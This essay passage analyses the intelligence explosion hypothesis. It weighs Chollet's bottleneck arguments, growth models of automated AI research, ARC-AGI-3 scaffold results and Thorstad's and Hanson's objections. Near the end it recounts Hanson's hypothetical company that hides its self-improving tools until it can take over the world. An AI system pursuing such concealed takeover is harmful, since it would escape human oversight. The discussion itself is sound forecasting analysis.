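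Many machines working together can fill the gap in Good's argument, even if no single machine outdoes everyone. Yudkowsky says he does not see what the word "individual" adds to Chollet's description, because a hundred agents that act coherently have the same effect as one. A company can run many copies of a model and give them the tools its engineers already use. The copies then compete as one group of researchers against another, as in the automated workforce that Chan and colleagues describe. Chollet's argument is much weaker against an AI workforce that starts with an existing laboratory than against a lone machine that starts with nothing.

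### Bottlenecks and the record of science

Chollet told Fridman that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but that it does not usually lead to an explosion, because relieving one bottleneck exposes another. He gave the example of a device whose engine pushes harder the more the device accelerates. Air resistance would eventually limit its speed, and in a vacuum the speed of light would.

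Chollet's main evidence is science, which he considers the closest existing thing to a self-improving superhuman AI. Science produces technology, such as computers and the internet, that speeds up science. Yet Chollet believes that science uses exponentially more people and money to produce roughly constant progress. He cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the importance of major discoveries over the past century or more and found no upward trend. Chollet expected AI to follow the same pattern, but he called this an intuition and said he was not trying to prove anything.

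Barak disagrees with him on this point. He thinks science has been accelerating because it supplies its own tools. Quantum physics, for example, helps engineers build computers, and computer simulations then help physicists. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracies. He also points out that world economic output has grown exponentially. He thinks the economy kept growing, and did not run out of wheat in the year 1200, because clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them.

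The growth of economic output refutes Chollet's statement that no complex real system grows exponentially. But the world's population and stock of machines grew too, so the economy is not an example of acceleration with fixed inputs. Nielsen's result has a similar weakness as evidence against an explosion. In human science, new researchers have to be born and educated, and better science does little to increase their number. If AI systems did the research, better AI could supply more researchers, so the research would produce part of its own growing input. Whether that would be enough for an explosion depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make.

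The strongest version of Chollet's claim is that human brains were never much of a bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining AI researchers who could think 1,000 times as fast but had only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guesses that they might make progress 50 times as fast, since they would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. His guess implies that only about 2% of the work could not be sped up, which would make the whole about 48 times as fast. If that share were 20%, the whole would go about five times as fast.

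Chollet is therefore right that a small fixed part of the work can cancel most of a very large gain. But intelligence would make no difference only if nearly all of the work were held up by something else. That was implausible for AI research in 2017, when people still wrote the code and chose the experiments. How much of the work would be held up now has to be measured.

### Whether general intelligence exists

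If general intelligence did not exist, saying that an AI had become more intelligent might have no clear meaning, and the intelligence explosion hypothesis might not either. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the concept of general intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) by comparing it with strength.

Alexander thinks "intelligence", like "strength", is one word for several abilities that usually go together. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and gripping things, and no mysterious essence of strength is needed to make this true. Whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, because each may win at different things. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have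 a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands is similar, at 0.76.

On this account, an intelligence explosion is conceivable, though Alexander says explicitly that this does not show one will happen. He imagines steroids in a box with a very tight lid, where anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger still. Writing was a similar step for human intelligence, and an AI better than people at designing chips might take another.

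Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that abilities will correlate in AI as they do in people. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, but there are so many of both that any single score depends on arbitrary choices about which to count. People do badly with most possible goals and environments. For example, we could not carry out our plans in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust, and we cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

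Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar to us. An image classifier that usually works well may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that such an error does not disprove broad ability, any more than falling for an optical illusion disproves it in a person. They also argue that a high IQ score does not prove broad ability in an AI, since the link between IQ tests and other abilities was found in humans. They expect people to remain better than AI at some things as long as the two are built differently.

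Alexander accepts that close comparisons may have no answer, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any reasonable measure. They disagree about whether getting better at one thing makes an AI better at most others. Alexander's evidence is that GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both halves of the SAT. This shows that a larger model with more training can improve in several ways at once, but not that an AI which had optimised itself for research would also get better at something like negotiation.

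An explosion of pace does not need such a link, though uneven ability could still slow the loop if machines were weak at an essential skill, such as choosing which experiment to run. Uneven ability is a larger problem for Good's outcome, in which machines surpass people at everything.

Yudkowsky does not think much depends on the word "intelligence". People have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, and he says a similar gap between AI and people would be worth worrying about whether or not it is called a difference in intelligence.

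### Intelligence as a social product

The newest version of the argument from surroundings is a different account of how an explosion would happen. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence has always come from interaction among different perspectives, and that even human intelligence belongs to groups more than to individuals. They reject the picture of one enormous mind that improves itself until it has godlike intelligence.

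They read history as a series of earlier intelligence explosions, each of which produced a new kind of group rather than a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored some of that collective intelligence in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the whole system did for the economy, but the system still worked. They see language models as continuing the series because the models learn from what people wrote over this history. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people and perhaps trillions of AI agents working together, and to resemble the growth of a city.

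Their evidence from AI concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate in this text, with different voices that question and check one another. By strengthening the debate, the researchers found that it helped explain the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Developers had not trained the models to debate, but rewarding correct answers alone made the debates more common.

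This finding weakens Chollet's case as much as it supports it. If reasoning is social and a single model can supply its own society, an AI may need less from the outside world than a person does. Evans and colleagues also note that an agent can start copies of itself, give them different parts of a task and combine the results, which no human researcher can do. But the copies may lack the distinct perspectives that Evans and colleagues emphasise, because copies of one model are likely to share many of its blind spots. Evans and colleagues also point out that current models produce only a single conversation, while effective human groups have specialists, hierarchies and organised disagreement.

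Evans and colleagues do not try to show whether the growth will be fast or slow. When they write that the intelligence explosion is "already here", they mean the new forms of cooperation, not years of progress made in months. Of the earlier explosions they list, language and writing took many generations to spread. A society of agents could develop much faster because its members can exchange text in seconds, or the people and institutions that belong to it could slow it down.

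### What follows if the surroundings can change

Chollet's arguments show that what a system can do depends on its situation as well as its design, but not that the situation stays the same. He concludes that intelligence grows only when mind, body and environment develop together, which allows for an explosion if all three can develop quickly.

Suppose each product in Chollet's factory passes through three machines that can handle 100, 120 and 150 items an hour. Replacing the slowest with one that handles 1,000 raises output only to 120, so Chollet is right if nothing else in the factory changes. But the owner can also replace the other two machines with equally fast ones. If that takes a week, output soon reaches 1,000. If each new machine takes three years to build, the first replacement makes little difference for a long time.

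Yudkowsky's examples show that people get around bottlenecks, which refutes the claim that surroundings set a permanent limit. But they don't show that people can do this quickly or with few resources. Feeding a growing world, for example, took centuries of changes in farming. In 2017 both sides argued mostly about whether limits exist, but a rapid intelligence explosion depends more on the time and resources needed to remove each one.

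In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) distinguishes intelligence, a process, from skill, its product. A chess program may have great skill at chess but hardly any ability to learn another game. The ARC-AGI tests apply Chollet's definition through puzzles that are easy for people but new to the machine. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the third version, a set of small video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

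That month, Chollet said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that models performed poorly in these games because they relied on memory. He added that "a human is generally intelligent", whereas the essay had denied that general intelligence exists.

The scores then rose very quickly, and much of the rise came from changes around the models:

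- In July, OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. Its score tripled.
- Also in July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, described a scaffold that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and plan with it. With Claude models whose weights they left unchanged, they scored about 99% on the public games. They reran the games that went badly with a stronger model and kept the better score.
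- In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model in two scaffolds. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the scaffold also preserved its reasoning. The better result cost about $19,000 to produce and the worse one about $41,000.

These results give each side some support. Chollet told Fridman that writing notes is a way of putting intelligence outside the brain, and a model's score did depend heavily on what it could store and reread. But this part of its surroundings was easy to change. Engineers improved it within months, and the better arrangement also cost less for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which bears on how much experience an AI needs.

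However, the games are very simple. Chollet warned in March that each takes a person five or ten minutes to learn, compared with decades of learning in a human life, and that a near-perfect score would not amount to human-level ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that such tests measure a talent for one class of puzzle. People, not the AI, also made the changes to settings and scaffolds.

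An entry in the 2026 ARC Prize competition comes closer to an AI that changes its own situation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn each game by experiment and save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files for later use. Their weights are not trained on the test games. The agents scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model and no internet access. They could improve their notes and tools as they played, but they could not get more than the one graphics processor and nine hours provided for the competition run.

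## The argument from automated AI research

In its current form, the hypothesis is more about a company than a machine. The company hands more and more of its research to copies of its own models, and the whole research process improves. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a version of this argument in a 2025 paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Both later co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that their co-authors on that paper include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. They know AI research first-hand, though some of them work for companies trying to automate it.

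*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists what the improving system may include: human researchers, laboratories, computers, evaluation procedures, and the organisations that use new models. The system becomes self-amplifying when a gain in AI research ability brings enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. This can happen at any level of intelligence, so a company's research could become self-amplifying while its models were still worse than people at many other things. I. J. Good's explosion, by contrast, starts with a machine that surpasses every person at everything.

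### The loop

AI systems take over a growing share of writing training code, running experiments and choosing the next ones. This work produces better software, a term Chan and colleagues use to include algorithms, training data and the way a company organises its research. With better software, a company can use the same computers to run more AI researchers, because each copy needs less computing power, or to train more capable ones. Either way, the company has more research labour for the next round, and it can put improved models to work almost at once.

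Older technologies have loops of this kind too. Faster chips, for example, run better software for designing the next chips. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the work it does. Chip-design software speeds up only some of an engineer's tasks. As AI systems replace people in more tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

### How many AI researchers a company could run

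Models write text in short fragments called tokens, so the number of tokens a company can generate in a day indicates how much AI labour it can run. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

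10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a 2025 calculation by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways. OpenAI's chips could perform about 10²⁵ calculations a day for running models, and each GPT-5 token took 100 to 600 billion calculations, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Users also sent about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which suggests about 20 trillion tokens.

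Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person one hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, gives about 100,000.

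Even 100,000 is about ten times the staff of the leading AI companies, by Epoch AI's rough count, and not all of those staff are researchers. The conclusion that AI researchers could greatly outnumber human ones is fairly safe, but it depends on some generous assumptions. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. If it cost 100 times as much, an estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to 200,000. The estimate also uses all the computing power that OpenAI has for running models. Most of that power now serves customers, so managers would have to decide that research was worth more than the lost sales.

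Epoch AI warns that its figure applies only to tasks that AI can already do. On other tasks, adding copies may not help at all. For example, seven million AI workers could not do the work of a research department if they could not tell which experiments were promising.

Even if automated researchers are capable, it is unclear how much adding more of them would help. Chan and colleagues argue that it would help a great deal, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. But losing workers and gaining them can have very different effects. In a kitchen with ten cooks and ten stoves, sending nine cooks home would greatly reduce the number of meals served, but adding ninety would increase it little without more stoves.

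The workforce would also grow as software improved. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If the cost of running an AI researcher fell at those rates, the same budget would support 100 times as many in eight months to about two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, so software improvements alone would take longer.

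### The growth model

Growth in the workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because the remaining ideas may get harder to find at the same time. To compare the two effects, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour speeds up improvement. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If it is below 1, the speed less than doubles, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly further improvements get harder.

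What matters for acceleration is the percentage growth of A, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed staff, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before. A company can keep up a steady pace only by hiring, and it has to hire fast enough for E^λ to rise in step with A^β. For that to happen, λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, this is

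growth rate of A / growth rate of E = λ / β = r

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of doublings in software quality for each doubling of a company's research labour. If labour doubles every 12 months and software quality every 9, r is about 1.33. Cunningham and colleagues use the same ratio of growth rates, which researchers can in principle estimate from records of human research, before any full automation.

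Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Each doubling of the workforce yields r doublings of software quality, and each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce again. The number r plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a pile of uranium, but it has a definite meaning for AI research.

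Cunningham and colleagues reach an equivalent condition by adding up the routes through which better software affects further improvement. In the terms used here, the direct route has strength 1 − β, and the route in which AI supplies research labour adds λ. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. They cite Eth and Davidson, among others, who found that the direct route has historically been too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. The argument therefore depends on the second route.

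### What the numbers imply

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in their example, which gives an r of about 1.39. Both values are averages of central estimates for three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and they are very uncertain. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

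The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to halve the computing power needed for training. The next ones take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on, down to about two weeks for the ninth. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software quality has risen 512-fold and is growing more than ten times as fast as at the start.

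The table compares this case with three others that have the same first doubling. Pace means the growth rate of software quality.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months | 3.4 times |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 41 months | the same |
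| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 115% | 75 months | 0.3 times |

In the last row, λ is below β and progress slows. The AI workforce still doubles each time software quality does, but the difficulty of the work grows faster than the workforce. Software quality keeps rising and has no ceiling, but the ninth doubling takes more than a year. A company in this position would have fully automated its research without having an intelligence explosion.

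The second row has the same r as the first, but both exponents are half as large. Progress still accelerates, though it takes about 32 months to reach ten times the original pace. An estimate of r alone can therefore show whether automated research would speed up, but not how quickly, which depends on the difference between λ and β.

The individual exponents deserve more suspicion than they usually get. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with the warning by Chan and colleagues that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work or have trouble working in parallel. The equation also gives absurd results for a large enough workforce. If a company suddenly went from 2,000 researchers to 2 million, its progress would become about 16,000 times as fast (1,000^1.4), and the first doubling would take 12 minutes. Chan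 and colleagues avoid this by starting their calculation at today's pace, which leaves out any jump in speed when research is automated.

Ho and Whitfill object to the equation for this reason. Economists designed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, but researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much a sudden increase in labour can achieve. This alternative is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

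The first row of the table also implies singular growth, which is physically impossible, soon after it ends. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) months, or just under 19 months. The equation must be wrong by then, less than two months after the tenfold acceleration. The earlier part of the curve may still be right, but the forecast relies on the equation holding until very late.

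### The answer to the objection from surroundings

François Chollet objected that a mind cannot get far without tools, a culture and other people. In this version of the hypothesis, the AI researcher has these from the start, because each new copy begins work with the company's code, records of earlier experiments, computers and many colleagues.

People have been moving AI into these surroundings for several years. By Anthropic's account, its staff wrote code and documents until 2023 much as people at other technology companies did. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their own programs. From 2025, it says, agents could write and edit whole files. Each change gave the models more access to a workplace that people had already built, so the models never had to obtain a laboratory on their own.

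AI research is also unusually well suited to AI systems because the work is mostly digital and much of it has clear measures of success. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where AI may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

The reply is weaker against Chollet's other claim, that a mind's surroundings have to develop along with it. Some of those surroundings do develop in the loop, since better models are better colleagues, write better tools and can generate training data. The chips do not improve, because the argument is about what software can do alone. In the worked case, the workforce grows 512-fold while the number of chips for experiments stays the same, so each AI researcher ends up with 1/512 of the original share. More efficient software would let each researcher do more with that share, but Chan and colleagues consider the evidence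 mixed on whether this would be enough.

Chollet's conveyor belt comparison applies here too, with experiments as the part of the factory that has not changed. The company could buy more chips, and its AI might help design and pay for them, but the feedback would then no longer depend on software alone.

### What the argument still assumes

The step from human research to E = kA requires full automation. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish full automation from automatability, which means AI could match human researchers' improvements at the same cost. A company whose research is automatable might still keep people in the process because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

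Partial automation has a very different effect in the model. If people still do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, the company can do its research at most ten times as fast as before. Once it reaches that limit, better AI adds no more effective labour. With β at about 1, each doubling again takes twice as long as the last, so the initial burst of progress gives way to a slowdown. The company could escape the slowdown by automating the remaining tasks soon enough. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation can cause an explosion despite such tasks, but that model includes hardware as well as software. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

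The proportional link between E and A is also an assumption. It is reasonable if better software only makes AI researchers cheaper to run, since halving the cost allows a company to run twice as many. But if the software makes each researcher more capable, the modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a linear relationship, a choice they call potentially questionable. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, identifies the same link as the most uncertain, namely the extent to which better models would speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

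The error could be in either direction. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world, and Chan and colleagues suggest that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability could be worth more than the model allows for. But ability may also have risen much more slowly than efficiency. In the worked case, each doubling of software quality must expand the effective workforce by at least 65% to sustain the loop, because 1.65^1.40 is about 2.01, just enough to offset the added difficulty. Below that, progress slows even with these favourable values of λ and β.

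Software quality, A, may not be a single quantity. It is supposed to cover both models that do old tasks with less computing power and models that do tasks no earlier model could do, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. How A is measured affects their own calculation, because their estimates of r come from the efficiency of training models, while the size of the workforce depends most directly on the efficiency of running them. Nobody knows whether research yields equal gains in both.

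A single number can also fail to show a bottleneck within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If each uses half of the computing power, overall efficiency would only double even if the first came to need no computing power at all. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. Progress could then come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts, each ending when the improvable part has no gains left.

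The calculation also keeps λ and β constant through all nine doublings. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, and they don't know how much progress is possible before then. If r stayed at 1.39 for only two doublings, the pace would rise by about 70% over eight months and then begin to fall.

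## The argument that the feedback loop will weaken

Many sceptics accept that AI helps to build better AI but doubt that this help will grow fast enough to keep progress accelerating. David Thorstad makes the most systematic case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. His objections concern how fast their intelligence would grow from there, and for how long.

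### How much growth the hypothesis needs

Thorstad argues against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2% a year and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Neither looks much like an explosion, so most supporters assume that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

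Rapid growth is common, but it usually levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 was a little over 8 billion, and the projections Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that a long period of accelerating growth is implausible to begin with, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence.

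That standard is fair for a thousandfold rise in intelligence, but an explosion in the pace of progress requires less. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, two years of progress amounts to only five or six doublings. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI abilities enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety.

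Thorstad finds the philosophers' arguments too weak to meet his standard. Chalmers's comparison of Alan Turing with an average person comes from the first years of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so the example does not show even one full round of the loop.

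Bostrom gives five reasons to expect that improvement would stay easy. Thorstad accepts three as plausible events: faster brain emulations, more training text and better hardware. He agrees that each would bring a gain, but argues that Bostrom does not show the gains would be large or lasting. For example, an AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because no person has read more than a tiny part of the library. Thorstad regards the other two reasons, a final clever insight and a shift to improvement through the AI's own general reasoning, as restatements of the hypothesis.

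These criticisms do not apply to the later argument by Chan and colleagues, which relies on estimates of software progress and does not depend on Turing or a missing insight. Thorstad's general reasons for expecting growth to slow still apply to it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easiest fish first, and each later catch takes longer. One of his examples is drug research in the United States, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

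His example from computing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doublings continued from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each one took about 18 times as many researchers as at the start.

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject, not the researcher. That is right, but the speed of research also depends on the number of researchers, and copies of an AI may multiply faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 1,000 researcher-years, and each later doubling takes 50% more work than the one before.

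| Doubling | Researcher-years needed | Months with 1,000 researchers throughout | Months if the workforce doubles each time software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 1,500 | 18 | 9 |
| Third | 2,250 | 27 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 3,375 | 41 | 5.1 |
| Fifth | 5,063 | 61 | 3.8 |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but progress slows in one and accelerates in the other. If each step took more than twice as much work as the last, progress would slow even with the growing workforce.

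The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. This puts r, the returns to research effort, at about 5, far above the threshold of 1. The best-known case of ideas getting harder to find therefore comes from a field that could have accelerated sharply if better chips had supplied more chip researchers. This did not happen because the researchers were people, and better chips did not add to their number.

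So declining research productivity doesn't by itself set a limit, or even cause a slowdown. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include it. But the chip figures cannot show that AI research would accelerate, because the industry also greatly increased its spending on factories over those years, and the difficulty of improving AI software may grow much faster than it did for chips.

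Physical limits could also weaken the feedback loop, and no number of researchers can remove a law of physics. Thorstad notes that the best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more densely makes them harder to cool, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The size of an atom limits how far transistors can shrink, but heat and cost are more like delays, because engineers may find cooler designs or raise more money. None of these constraints shows how much further AI could improve using existing chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so for at least some kinds of thinking the physical limit on efficiency must be far beyond today's machines.

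### Whether more computing means more intelligence

Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chip grew from 3,500 to 114 billion, or about 33 million times. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad infers that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling rose roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

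But a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. The survey measured chess and Go by Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, 800 points a hundred to one, and 1,200 points a thousand to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The choice of scale also matters to Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires a scale on which gains in intelligence stay proportionate.

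The dispute over Bostrom's use of Moore's law also depends on the choice of scale. Bostrom supposed that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and inferred that each unit of improvement was getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort rose 18-fold, so improvement was getting harder. But Bostrom measures the effort needed for one more unit, not one more doubling. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million times. With 18 times the effort, researchers were adding about 3 million times as many transistors a year, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's conclusion holds only if improvement is measured in units of intelligence, and intelligence grew far more slowly than transistor counts. He is right that nobody has shown otherwise, but that means the figures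 on chip research do little to support either side.

Part of this problem disappears for automated research, because a company with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of the same model, however it defines intelligence. How much the extra copies can do is still uncertain.

### One slow step

Chollet argued that relieving one bottleneck exposes another, and Thorstad adds arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. Writing code and analysing results takes 90 of those hours, and AI can do that work. The other 10 hours go to something AI cannot speed up, perhaps waiting for an experiment to finish.

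| Speed of the part AI can do | Total time | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 hours | as before |
| 10 times as fast | 9 + 10 = 19 hours | 5.3 times as fast |
| 100 times as fast | 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 hours | 9.2 times as fast |
| Instant | 0 + 10 = 10 hours | 10 times as fast |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

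and however large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p). The share has to be a share of the time. Thorstad speaks of nine-tenths of an algorithm's components, but nine components out of ten might take up half of the running time or nearly all of it, and the maximum speed-up would be 2 in one case and far above 10 in the other.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't rule out an explosion, because a company that did research ten times as fast would finish ten years' work in one. It also doesn't limit how capable AI can eventually become, since a slow step delays a project but doesn't stop it. The 10 hours of waiting could also shrink if, as Yudkowsky expects, better researchers choose smaller experiments. Cutting the wait to 5 hours would raise the maximum speed-up from 10 to 20 times.

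Thorstad answers that improving hardware means mining materials, building factories and generating large amounts of energy, and that nobody should expect all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This argument is convincing for hardware.

When ideas also get harder to find, a slow step turns an early burst of progress into a slowdown, as in the growth model. Suppose a company's effective research labour jumps tenfold and then stays there because of a slow step, while each doubling of software quality takes twice as much work as the last. If the first doubling would have taken 4.5 months before the jump, it now takes about two weeks, and the next three take about one, two and four months. Software quality rises 16-fold in under seven months, compared with a year and a half at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. But the fifth doubling takes about seven months, which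 is slower than the pace before the jump, and the sixth takes over a year. This is probably the strongest argument that the loop will start strongly and then weaken, and it depends on the slow step staying slow.

### Improvement spread across many parties and parts

In 2008 Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson argued that improvement normally comes from many parties who improve different things and trade the results. Tools help people make other tools, and now and then a group of tools improve one another unusually fast. In *Fund UberTool?* Hanson imagined an investor considering a company that claims to have found such a group and plans to keep its improvements secret until it can take over the world. Hanson was doubtful because no more than three of these bursts in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the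 growth rate of the world economy substantially.

Hanson also expected an AI's ability to come mostly from a large stock of knowledge, not from a few insights into its design. He was partly right, since much of language models' ability comes from the large amount of text they learn from. But he had in mind projects such as Cyc, whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a database by hand since the 1980s. The developers of language models could copy much of what people had already written, so acquiring knowledge turned out to be less of an obstacle to fast progress than it appeared in 2008.

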